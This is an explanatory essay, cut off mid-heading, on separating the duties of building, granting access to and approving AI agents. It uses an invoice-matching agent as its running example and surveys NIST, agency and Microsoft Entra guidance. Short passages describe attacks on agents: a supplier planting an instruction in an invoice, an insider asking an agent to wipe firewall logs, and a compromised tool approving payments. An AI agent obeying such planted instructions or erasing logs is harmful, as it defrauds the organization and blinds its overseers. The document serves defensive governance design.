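# Separation of duties for creating, permissioning and approving AI agents inside organizations

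## What separation of duties means and why creating an agent needs it

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no single party can complete it alone. Bookkeepers relied on it long before computers. The clerk who wrote up the cash book did not also hold the cash, and the person who ordered goods did not sign the cheque for them. It now applies to AI agents too, because some organizations let ordinary staff build them. A builder designs and configures the agent, an access administrator gives it access to systems and data, and an approver decides whether it may go into use. If one person has all three roles, an agent can start working on the organization's records before anyone else has looked at the agent.

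### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. The tools are functions of other software, such as a database query, a command that sends an email or a form in a finance system. The agent's software gives the model a goal and a description of each tool, and the model outputs a structured request that specifies one tool and its inputs. The software runs that tool and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next request. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

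A person reads a chatbot's output and decides whether to act on it, but an agent can act without waiting for that decision. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents as systems meant to run without continuous human intervention. Their designers set "triggers", conditions that start the agent whether or not anyone is present. The number of tools available to agents has also grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard, with a rising share that act on other systems.

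Suppose an accounts payable employee at a company with 2,000 staff spends much of each week comparing suppliers' invoices with purchase orders, and wants an agent to do it. The agent would open each invoice that arrives in a shared mailbox, find the purchase order in the purchasing system, compare the supplier, quantities and prices, and draft a payment in the finance system if they match. A supervisor would still release the money. The agent therefore needs access to read the mailbox and purchase orders and to draft payments, but not to release payments or change suppliers' bank details.

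An agent identity is the account or credential under which an agent signs in and which appears in the logs. Signing in establishes who is asking (authentication). The system must separately determine whether that account may, for example, open a mailbox or draft a payment (authorization). The agent's permissions are the list of what its account may do. If an employee let the agent use the employee's own login, the logs would show the agent's payment drafts as the employee's, with no way to tell the person's work from the software's. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends instead that developers make each agent a distinct "principal" with its own keys or certificates. The term comes from older security writing, where it means whatever holds permissions in a computer system and is therefore the unit of accountability.

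Companies already have service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, and an agent may well sign in through one. A conventional program, such as a payroll export that runs every night, performs the same steps each time, so a reviewer who has read the code knows more or less how its account will behave. An agent's model chooses its steps as it works, partly based on text it receives along the way, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may take different actions even when the prompts look identical. A list of permissions therefore shows only the outer limit of what an agent's account could do, while for a conventional service account it is a fair description of what will happen.

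### From two keys to two people

The computing version of the principle dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for keeping information from unauthorized use. One of them, "separation of privilege", came from Roger Needham's 1973 observation that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Accident and deception deserve as much attention as dishonesty when someone creates an agent, because an honest builder who misconfigures the agent or is fooled by an outsider is at least as easy to imagine as a dishonest one.

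David Clark and David Wilson brought separation of duties from bookkeeping into computer security in a 1987 paper that contrasted commercial security with military security. They argued that commercial systems guard against fraud and error mainly through well-formed transactions, which allow data to change only through approved procedures, and separation of duty. They considered separation of duty necessary because a computer cannot directly check that its records match the outside world, for example that the goods on an invoice arrived. An organization can check this indirectly by splitting an operation into parts and giving each part to a different person, so that a false record goes undetected only if several people make mistakes or collude.

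Clark and Wilson also had a rule that whoever certified a program as fit to change protected data could not run it. This is probably the closest precedent for the rules for approving agents. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) points out that the model never recorded who the certifier was, so a security administrator had to remember the name and enforce the rule by hand.

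Simon and Zurko describe separation of duty as making two or more people responsible for completing a task or a set of related tasks. In their example, a person who can both create and approve purchase orders can invent one and pocket the money. If those powers are divided between two people, they can still commit the fraud, but they have to conspire, which carries a greater risk of exposure. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for an operation at random, so that any pair who had agreed to cheat could not count on being assigned to it together.

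Separation of duties also applies to the people who run the controls. Under the US government's standard wording, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, security staff who administer access should not also administer audit. It also states that violations can span several systems. A check on one application alone can therefore miss them, which matters for the invoice agent because it would access three systems.

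Separation of duties divides the steps of a process among different people. The two-person rule is narrower and requires two people to take part in the same step before it takes effect, as when two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile. The US standards agency NIST lists the two-person rule among its security controls as "dual authorization". NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and tells organizations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response.

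Banks have used both together for decades. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, a 1990 paper by Nash and Poland, describes the RGL250, a handheld device that produced authentication codes for payment instructions between bank branches. A clerk typed in the instruction, then one officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team had to approve it, in either order, before the device would display the code. Clerks did not log in, because the officers were responsible for the accuracy of what the clerks typed. Several thousand units were in use, and auditors accepted them. The invoice agent would have roughly the same role as the clerk, preparing payments that someone else is responsible for, which is tolerable only if that person really checks them.

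### Static separation, dynamic separation and least privilege

Nash and Poland describe almost the same office as the running example. Their invoice passes through three transactions. Someone enters it, someone verifies that the goods arrived and that the price matches what the supplier agreed, and someone authorizes payment. Static separation assigns each job to a fixed group. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them, and supervisors authorize payment, and nobody may belong to two of the groups.

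They objected that offices do not work that way. A purchasing officer with time to spare will help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor will verify a complicated one, but officers never verify invoices they entered themselves. Their rule, which they called object-based separation, therefore lets a user perform a transaction on an item if the user has permission for that type of transaction and has performed no other transaction on that item. This is a form of dynamic separation, in which people may hold both roles but may not use both on the same case.

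A static rule would bar anyone who builds agents from ever approving one. A dynamic rule would bar people only from approving agents they built themselves, so a finance systems analyst could build an agent in March and approve a colleague's in April. The company can enforce the static rule by comparing two membership lists, but to enforce the dynamic rule it needs a history of who did what. Nash and Poland proposed labeling each item with the name of the person who performed each type of transaction, so that the system could refuse anyone already named for another step. An agent would need a similar record of who built it, who granted its access and who approved it.

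Simon and Zurko found no single accepted meaning for separation of duty, and the term "dynamic" is especially easy to misread. In its simplest version, dynamic separation means only that a user may not have two conflicting roles active at the same time. An employee could build an agent, switch roles and then approve it without breaking the rule. Anyone buying or writing a control described as dynamic separation therefore needs to know whether it checks the role in use or the history of the particular agent.

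Static rules can also fail when too few authorized people are available. Nash and Poland noticed that at lunchtime, the only person in the office with authority for a step may already have handled the item. If the rules then stop the work, staff break them, for example by "borrowing" passwords. Nash and Poland proposed letting a second authorized person redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, much as someone might cross out a signature on a form and have a colleague sign instead.

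Separation of duties differs from least privilege, although the same guidance usually recommends both. Least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder formulated it, means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. It limits how much power one party holds, while separation of duties limits which powers one party may combine. Our accounts payable employee could build an agent with exactly the right permissions, grant them and approve the result, which would satisfy least privilege but breach separation of duties. Three conscientious people could also divide those steps among themselves and still give the agent access to the entire finance system when it needs only part of it, which would satisfy separation of duties but breach least privilege.

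### How organizations normally hand out access

Identity governance is the process an organization uses to request, approve, review and remove access. When a new clerk joins accounts payable, a manager requests an account, someone with authority approves the request, and an administrator creates the account and attaches the permissions. Reviewers check the account periodically, and an administrator closes it when the clerk leaves. NIST's account-management control likewise calls for approval of requests to create accounts, monitoring of their use, periodic review, and notice to the responsible managers when an account is no longer needed or when its user leaves or changes jobs. NIST lets each organization set the intervals and choose the approvers.

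NIST's list of account types includes service accounts, so an agent's account nominally has a place in the cycle already, though people dispute whether methods built for staff and fixed programs suit agents. In the cycle, a request is supposed to come first, and somebody is supposed to consider it before any access exists. Suppose instead that the company's agent-building tool issues an identity as soon as the employee saves the agent, and connects the agent to the mailbox and the finance system through the employee's existing logins. One person has then requested, approved and granted access in one click, and the periodic review is the first step at which anyone else might see the agent.

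### Why creation is a privileged act

Employees create documents, calendar entries and spreadsheets without needing a second person's approval. Creating an agent is different because it can also create a new holder of authority. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "propagation" for the case in which a principal with access to something authorizes another principal to use it. For example, an employee who can read a mailbox and draft payments might create an agent that can do the same, even while the employee is on holiday or after the employee has moved to another department. If the company closes the employee's finance access on the day of the move, the agent's account stays active unless someone recorded the link between the two. Some agents can also create further agents, which extends the chain.

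The other reason is that people who lack the authority can use it through a program that has it. Norm Hardy named this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics about its use. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

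The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. It had both the customer's authority and Tymshare's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. He preferred to use a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so that the customer could pass along only the rights the customer had.

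In Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct when the engineers wrote it and "became wrong" when they added the permission. A reviewer who had read every line beforehand would have been right to approve it. So a review of an agent's design cannot replace a decision about its access, and a new permission can introduce a fault in an agent that someone approved last year. This is a good reason to treat granting access as a separate decision, made by someone other than the builder.

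Agents make the old problem easier to trigger because the deputy now takes requests in ordinary language. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. In another scenario, a procurement agent has wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and the company checked its permissions only when it was first deployed. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted agent identity. The agencies wrote both scenarios as hypothetical illustrations, but neither depends on unusual circumstances, and the second closely resembles our invoice agent.

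The person who borrows an agent's authority may not work for the company. Surapani and colleagues observe that the person who asks for a task, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. They treat prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, as a form of the confused deputy. Their example is a mailbox that the agent is allowed to read and strangers can write to. A supplier, or someone posing as one, could put a line in an invoice telling the agent to treat the purchase order as matched. The agent might then use its own account in the finance system, which the supplier has no access to, to record the match and leave the payment waiting for the supervisor.

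Even if nobody attacks the agent, creating it can undo a separation of duties that the finance department already had, without anyone changing a single person's permissions. The invoice agent performs the first two of Nash and Poland's three transactions, entering and verifying, on every invoice, which their rule would not allow any person to do. The builder, who may have had authority for only one of those steps, has written the instructions for both. If the builder is also the supervisor who releases payments, one person's judgment shapes all three steps, although the logs would show an agent and a human each doing their part.

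### When an agent is no worse than a macro

People have automated office work for decades without this separation of duties. An employee can write a spreadsheet macro, a small script that runs inside the spreadsheet, and use it on invoices the same afternoon. One objection is that an agent with little access can do no more damage than the macro, and that requiring three people for every small agent would waste time and teach people to avoid the process. The agencies' reasoning partly supports this. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, which implies that an agent with trivial privileges introduces little. Nash and Poland's example of borrowed passwords also shows what can happen when rules stop people working.

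I think the objection is right about agents that share a macro's limits. A macro typically runs under its user's own account, when the user starts it, and reaches only what the user can already reach. As long as the author keeps the file private, no one else can use the author's access through it. An agent with the same limits gives its creator no lasting or transferable authority. But its model may make mistakes that a macro would not, and a malicious invoice may mislead it, so it also matters that the agent cannot send messages or change shared records.

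A first version of the invoice agent might run only when the employee starts it, read only the invoices and purchase orders the employee selects, and write its comparison into a private spreadsheet. A poisoned invoice could produce a wrong row in that spreadsheet, which the employee would have to catch, as with a faulty formula. A separate approver would add delay but little safety. The version the employee wants runs automatically whenever an invoice arrives in mail from outside, uses a standing identity, and writes to the finance system. The reasons for letting a macro go without a separate approver don't apply to this version. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which might rule out even drafting payments.

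A small agent can grow after it has been exempted. The employee may need to change only a few settings to turn the first version into the second: add a trigger, connect the mailbox and grant permission to write drafts. If the employee can make those changes alone, the exemption ends up covering an agent that nobody would have exempted. A company that exempts harmless agents therefore still has to stop builders from adding access themselves.

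## Dividing the duties among people

If builders cannot add access themselves, the company has to decide who can, and who takes the other steps in creating and running an agent. There are eight steps in all. Someone proposes the agent by describing its task and the access it would need. Someone builds it by writing its instructions and choosing its tools. Someone grants it access, and someone approves it for use. Someone publishes it, making it available to people other than its builder. Once it is running, someone monitors its logs and results, someone changes its instructions or tools as the work changes, and someone switches it off if it goes wrong.

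### Which duties one person may combine

One person should not hold duties that let them both commit an error or fraud and conceal it in the normal course of work. This is the basic idea in *Implementing Segregation of Duties*, a guide from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors. In accounting, it means that different people authorize a transaction, have custody of the assets and record what happened. The guide also mentions a fourth duty, verification, which may be incompatible with the other three.

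The table applies ISACA's test to all 28 pairs of the eight duties. The answers are judgments, with one exception. The rule that the same person may not both grant access and monitor follows from NIST's rule that people who administer access should not also administer audit.

| Duties | May one person hold both? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of propose, build and change | Yes | None of them gives the agent access or puts it into use, as long as each change goes back to the approver |
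| Propose, build or change, and grant access | No | The person could give the agent anything it lacked without having to explain why |
| Propose, build or change, and approve | No | The person would be judging their own request or their own work |
| Propose, build or change, and publish | Only if the platform releases exactly the approved version | Otherwise the person could swap in a different version after approval |
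| Propose, build or change, and monitor | Yes, but not as the only monitor | The person knows what normal results look like, but could overlook or hide a fault |
| Grant access and approve | Only for agents with limited access | The builder still needs a second person, but that person would be accepting permissions they chose |
| Publish, and grant access or approve | Yes, except for agents that move money | The approval already names the intended users |
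| Grant access and monitor | No | The person could add a permission and then ignore its use in the logs |
| Approve and monitor | Only for agents with limited access | The person would be checking their own judgment |
| Publish and monitor | Yes | The publisher did not choose what the agent does |
| Switch off and any other duty | Yes | Switching off only removes power |

Most of these restrictions can apply per agent rather than to a person's whole job, as in Nash and Poland's rule for invoices. The restriction against one person both granting access and monitoring should be permanent, because someone who can edit one agent's logs can usually edit every agent's.

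Assigning two people does not guarantee that they will judge the agent independently. If the approver reports to the builder, or the builder fills in the approver's form, the company has divided the duties as the table requires but gained little.

### Switching an agent off

Any authorized person should be able to switch an agent off without asking anyone. NIST warns against requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response, as it would if an agent were drafting wrong payments on a Friday evening. The company can safely give many people the power to switch it off, including the supervisor who sees the payment drafts and whoever answers the IT helpdesk at night.

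Switching off an agent should suspend its identity and leave its configuration and logs intact. If switching off deleted the agent, a dishonest builder could use it to destroy evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it. The approver should decide whether to switch the agent back on, because that puts it into use again.

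A single person can stop an agent by mistake or out of spite. For the invoice agent this does little harm, since invoices wait in the mailbox and staff process them by hand. When an agent's work cannot simply stop, the approver should ask for a safe fallback in advance. The agencies recommend designing agents so that some functions keep working when others fail.

### The policy "at least k people"

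"No single person can do it all" is clear enough for three duties but becomes vague when there are dozens of permissions and hundreds of staff. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, a 2007 report that extends their 2004 conference paper, gave the policy an exact form:

ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩, where 1 < k ≤ n

The p's are the n permissions that a sensitive task requires. The policy holds if no group of k − 1 users has all n permissions between them, so at least k users must cooperate to complete the task.

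Buying goods, for example, takes four steps: ordering, matching the invoice to the order, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorizing payment. Requiring a different person for each step may be excessive, so an organization could set two policies instead. The first requires at least three people to cover all four steps, and the second requires at least two people to cover ordering and payment. Suppose Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, while Bob can order goods and match invoices. This arrangement satisfies the second policy, because neither of them can both order goods and authorize payment. It violates the first, because the two of them can complete all four steps.

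Most companies check such a policy only indirectly, by putting permissions into roles, giving people roles, and declaring some pairs of roles mutually exclusive, so that no user may have both. Li and colleagues insist that the policy is the objective and that this rule is a mechanism for achieving it. The rule applies to one user at a time and depends only on the names of that user's roles. Whether it enforces the policy depends on which permissions are in the roles, and those can change after someone writes the rule.

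They also found that checking the role rule is quick, because the computer only counts each user's roles. Checking the policy directly is coNP-complete in general, so every known method can take exponentially long on the worst cases, and the computer may have to try a great many groups of users. But when k is 2, each group is one person, so the computer only checks whether anyone has all the permissions the policy covers.

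The third check is whether a set of role rules guarantees the policy, no matter who joins which role later. Li and colleagues proved that this check is coNP-complete even in the simplest case, with rules about pairs of roles and k equal to 2. It is hard because one permission may be in several roles, so the checker must search for any permitted combination of roles that covers every permission on the list. The result surprised them because researchers had for years accepted exclusive roles, without question, as a way to enforce such policies.

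This result is less of a problem for creating agents, because the list has only three permissions (create, grant and approve). Anyone who breaks the policy therefore needs at most three roles, one for each permission. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. A computer could easily check every combination of up to three of those roles, about 366 million in all. They also show how to translate the general problem into a form that existing solver programs usually handle well. The company needs to repeat the check only when the permissions in its roles change.

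Maintaining separation-of-duty policies may be a bigger problem than the computation. Groll, Kern and colleagues write in *A Framework for Managing Separation of Duty Policies* that large, highly regulated companies have a huge number of these policies and must continually maintain them to keep them accurate. A new agent-building tool adds its own roles, often with names that aren't in any existing rule.

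### A role that defeats the rule

Suppose the company defines three roles. A Builder can create agents, an Access administrator can grant them access, and an Approver can approve them. The policy is that creating an agent, granting it access and approving it must take at least two people. To enforce this, the company makes the Builder and Approver roles mutually exclusive. This works if these are the only roles, because nobody can both create and approve agents.

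The agent-building tool also comes with a Platform administrator role, which includes all three permissions so that someone can fix problems. The IT manager has this role.

| Person | Roles | Permissions | Breaks the role rule? | Breaks the policy (k = 2)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance analyst | Builder, Access administrator | create, grant | No | No |
| Finance controller | Approver | approve | No | No |
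| IT manager | Platform administrator | create, grant, approve | No | Yes |

The IT manager can create an agent, connect it to the finance system and approve it, and the compliance report will show no violations. Making Platform administrator exclusive with the other three roles would not help, because that role alone gives the IT manager all three permissions. Li and colleagues proved more generally that, when no role inherits from another, exclusive-role rules cannot enforce a policy requiring at least k people if fewer than k roles together contain all the permissions. The company therefore has to remove at least one permission from Platform administrator. The direct check for k = 2, which compares the permissions of each of the 2,000 people with the list of three, would have found the problem immediately.

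The table shows two other weaknesses. The finance analyst can both create agents and grant them access, which the policy permits but the duty table forbids. The company therefore needs a second policy requiring two people to be involved in creating an agent and granting it access, much as Li and colleagues added one for ordering and paying. If the company wants three people involved, even the first two rows fail, because the analyst and the controller have all three permissions between them. For k = 3, all three ordinary roles must be mutually exclusive.

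Even a Platform administrator without those permissions could be a problem, because a person who can assign roles can make themselves an Approver for five minutes. This breaks Li and colleagues' assumption that having one permission never implies having another. It is safer to count the power to assign roles as including every permission those roles grant.

The policy can also fail when someone's permissions change. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to authorize payments. He can then pay for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. Similarly, an employee who builds an agent and then moves to the approval team could approve that agent if it is still in the queue. The company can cancel an employee's pending requests when they change roles, or keep a history for each agent.

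The policy also counts user accounts, although the company cares about people. A NIST control requires administrators to use an ordinary account for ordinary work, so an administrator often has two accounts. A check that treats them as two people will miss an administrator who builds an agent with one and approves it with the other. Programs also sign in with their own identities, which Microsoft calls service principals. Role checks based on security groups may not apply to these identities, according to *Control 2.8*, practitioner guidance for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's tools. The guidance recommends auditing their permissions separately every quarter.

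### Matching the number of people to the risk

*Control 2.8* avoids the objection about macros by sorting agents into three zones and requiring the full set of people only for enterprise agents. A personal agent needs no separation of duties. An agent that a team shares needs the team owner's approval, and its creator cannot approve it. An enterprise agent needs four different people to create, review, approve and deploy it.

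These zones depend mainly on who uses the agent. An agent that drafts payments would count as low risk if only one employee used it, even though the six agencies tie an agent's risk to its privileges. The design below sorts agents mainly by what they can do, and a wider audience is another reason to place an agent at a higher risk level.

| Tier | What the agent can do | Who must take part before use | Fewest people |
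|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | Runs only when its creator starts it, reads only what the creator selects, writes to a private file | Builder | 1 |
| Shared | Reads internal records or serves a team, but changes nothing that others rely on | Builder, and one person who grants access and approves | 2 |
| Business records | Writes to records that others rely on, or runs without anyone starting it | Builder, access administrator, approver | 3 |
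| Money and access | Releases payments, changes bank details or grants access to others | Builder, access administrator, two independent approvers | 4 |

The invoice agent the employee wants belongs in the third tier, because it drafts payments and a supervisor releases the money. If the company let the agent release payments below $500 itself, the agent would move to the fourth tier. The agencies advise keeping agents away from sensitive tasks, which would leave the fourth tier empty. A company that uses that tier anyway should at least make it the hardest to enter.

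If two approvers use the same "approve" permission, the formal policy still lists only three permissions, and three people are enough to cover them. To require four people, the company has to split the permission, for example into a finance approval and a security approval, and set k to 4. The split also gives the approvers different questions to answer. If they had the same question, each might assume that the other had checked it properly.

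Someone other than the builder should assign the tier, or the platform should work it out from the permissions, because a builder in a hurry has a reason to understate what the agent can do. If a change moves the agent to a new tier, such as by giving it a trigger or write access, the people required for that tier have to take part before the change takes effect. The agencies similarly recommend phased deployment, with access and autonomy increasing as operators learn how the agent behaves, and controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself.

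Builders could also get around the tiers by splitting one agent into several. For example, one agent could read invoices and write its conclusions to a list, and another could pay whatever is on the list. The first would look like a "Shared" agent, but it would effectively decide who receives money. NIST's advice to consider all systems together when separating duties suggests assigning a single tier to the whole chain of agents.

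How much delay to accept is a matter of judgment. *Control 2.8* gives no figures for how long its approvals take or how many bad agents they stop.

### What a ten-person firm can do

A firm with ten staff cannot find four independent people for each agent, and the only person who understands the software may also run it. But it can usually find two. The bookkeeper could build the invoice agent, and a director could grant its access and approve it. Because the invoice agent is third-tier and this is only a second-tier process, the firm needs other safeguards to compensate.

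DP WAT's *Segregation of Duties & Dual Control Policy* shows how one firm handles duties it cannot divide. The same people can both change and release its website. The firm records this exception in its risk register and reviews it during internal audits and management reviews. In place of separation, it relies on logging, strong sign-in and checking changes after the fact. This is far easier to manage for a website than for payments, because the firm can restore an old version of the site but may not be able to recover money sent to a fraudster.

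The firm's outside accountant could be the reviewer for the invoice agent. Each month the accountant could compare the agent's payment drafts with the bank statement and a sample of the original invoices, and check whether the agent's instructions or permissions have changed. The accountant should get the logs directly from the software, since the bookkeeper could edit an export. Neither the bookkeeper nor the agent should be able to write to those logs.

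A review after the fact detects problems but does not prevent them, so the firm should also limit what can go wrong between reviews. It could allow the agent only to draft payments, have the bank require a director to release each one, and cap the daily total. A monthly review is too infrequent if the firm could not survive the worst losses the agent might cause in a month.

### What official texts require

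Some official guidance uses "separation of duties" to mean dividing duties among people, and some uses it to mean dividing them among agents while they are running. A company could fully follow the second kind of guidance and still let one employee create, permission and approve every agent.

The six-agency guidance, published in May 2026, belongs to the second kind. It advises government, critical infrastructure and industry on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Its one explicit recommendation on separation of duties is to give agents roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and expiry dates for any authority they delegate. In the invoice example, a Reader would open the mail and extract the figures, an Actuator would draft the payment, and an Orchestrator would pass work between them. A supplier's hidden instruction would then reach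 an agent with no access to the finance system, though it might still corrupt the figures that the agent passes on.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by several agents. For high stakes, they recommend human approval as well. They say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when a human must approve. They also tell organizations to define who is legally accountable for agents and who owns the risk, and to have third parties regularly review systems with powerful access. But the guidance doesn't cover who may create an agent or whether its creator may also approve it.

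NIST's control on separation of duties, AC-5, is about people. It requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set up system access to match. Each organization decides which duties to list. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, for example, bases its list on NIST's publications and assigns development, testing, administration, IT security and provisioning to different individuals. This division would prevent the person who builds an agent from also provisioning its access, provided that someone recognizes building an agent as development.

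AC-5 does not mention creating agents, but NIST's neighboring controls on least privilege may cover it. Under those controls, setting up system accounts is a security function that only people named by the organization may perform, and one control requires systems to stop ordinary users from doing it. If a tool issues an agent identity whenever an employee clicks "save", an ordinary user is arguably setting up an account. An organization that has adopted these controls would have to explain why that click is an exception.

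NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI, with versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed both as proposed use cases in October 2026. NIST had released an outline only for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications and does not act through tools.

US rules on financial reporting matter for any agent that writes to the accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 holds executives of listed companies responsible for the internal controls behind their financial statements. *Control 2.8* cites sections 302 and 404 of the act as requiring segregation of duties in financial systems. From this and other rules, it concludes that no one person should initiate, approve and deploy an agent without independent review. AC-5 and the six agencies include no such direct rule about creating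 agents, but this one is a practitioner's reading of the law and is not binding. The February 2026 version of *Control 2.8* also cites a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, for separating the people who develop models from those who validate them. Model validation is probably the closest existing equivalent in banks to independent approval of agents.

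The EU's AI Act regulates agents as AI systems but does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. The paper lists an agent that checks invoices and triggers payments as subject to data-protection law, but as high-risk under the AI Act only if it assesses creditworthiness. The act's stricter duties for high-risk systems would therefore probably not apply to the invoice agent.

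Singapore has moved furthest toward supervising agents in finance. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists agents among those forms. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), the main expectations are clear accountability, risk management across the AI life cycle, control of third-party AI and proportionality to risk. Proportionality allows tiers like those above. The parts on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and the life-cycle controls from October 2028.

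In July 2026 MAS and a group of financial firms also published a white paper on agents, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. According to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), the paper proposes a framework for agents to carry out financial tasks safely, which puts it with the six agencies' Readers and Actuators. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, so more specific expectations may follow.

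## Limiting who can create an agent

Rules about who may build, permission and approve agents cover only the agents that go through the process, and employees can get agents in many other ways. The accounts payable employee who wants an invoice agent could make one in office software the company already pays for, ask a developer to write one, sign up for a supplier's ready-made agent, or run one on a laptop. If an administrator blocks agent creation in the office software, the employee can still use the other three methods.

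Microsoft's system is useful to study in detail because Microsoft publishes a list of the routes into it, outside researchers have tested who can do what, and Microsoft changed who may use one of the routes in November 2026.

### Blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory that holds accounts for a company's staff and programs, and checks their identity when they sign in. Microsoft calls each company's directory a tenant. Entra Agent ID, an extension for agents, adds three main kinds of object: blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities.

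In Microsoft's design, every agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint. A blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside one tenant and creates agent identities there. The two are separate objects so that a supplier can keep one blueprint in its own tenant and let many customers use it, with one principal in each customer's tenant.

If the invoice company had three offices, it could make one blueprint for invoice agents and three agent identities, each with access only to its own office's mailbox. The logs would show which office's agent drafted a payment, and an administrator could stop all three from signing in by disabling the blueprint. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026).

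The agent identities have no passwords or certificates of their own. When an agent signs in, its software uses the blueprint's credential to get a short-lived token, then exchanges it for one that works for that agent identity. Whoever controls the blueprint therefore controls every agent made from it, as Datadog Security Labs points out.

Microsoft automatically makes the person who creates a blueprint its owner, and owners can create agent identities from it without any administrative role. Microsoft's setup page lists a senior role, Agent ID Administrator, as a requirement for adding a secret or certificate to a blueprint. But when Compass Security (2026), a security testing firm, ran about 460 tests of who could change what, blueprint owners succeeded at every action the firm tried on a blueprint, including adding a secret. A company that relied on Microsoft's list of roles would therefore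 underestimate what its blueprint owners can do.

### The routes into one tenant

The table below combines Microsoft's list of creation channels with the setting that took effect in November 2026.

| Route | Who can use it | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Entra's administration website | Any user if the new setting is on, otherwise people with the Agent ID Developer or Agent ID Administrator role | The setting "Users can create agent blueprints", and role assignments |
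| Scripts and command-line tools | The same people, through a tool the company has authorized | The same setting and roles, and the tool's own permissions |
| Programs that call Microsoft's programming interface by themselves | Any program with permission to create blueprints or agent identities | Permissions granted to programs |
| Microsoft products such as Copilot Studio | People who use the product | Each product's own settings |
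| Consent to an outside agent | Employees who sign in to it | The settings for user consent |
| A blueprint principal already in the tenant | The software behind it | Disabling or removing the principal |

The first three routes all use the same programming interface, Microsoft Graph, but under different authority. A script usually has delegated permissions, so it acts for the person who is signed in and can do only what that person may do. A program with application permissions acts on its own authority, with nobody signed in. If the company took the Agent ID roles away from every employee, a deployment program with the right application permission could still create blueprints. Anyone who could edit that program's instructions could create an agent through it, much as Tymshare's customers could write to the billing file through the compiler.

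Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* lists eight permissions to remove from programs so they can't create agents. One of these permissions also lets programs manage human users' accounts, so a company that removed it everywhere could break the software that sets up accounts for new staff.

Microsoft's list omits an older route. According to another Microsoft page, ordinary members of a tenant can register applications by default, and a registered application gets an account that a program can sign in with. A builder can run an agent under that account instead of an agent identity. Some agents from earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry already sign in this way. Application registration and blueprints have separate settings, so an administrator has to find and change both.

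Turning off only the newer switch could make things worse. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* warns that disabling agent identities altogether can push teams toward ordinary application accounts, which are less transparent. Microsoft has a commercial interest in people using its agent system, but the warning is sensible. A reviewer would see an agent that uses an application account as one more program in a long list, without the label that an agent identity provides.

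### What the default is now

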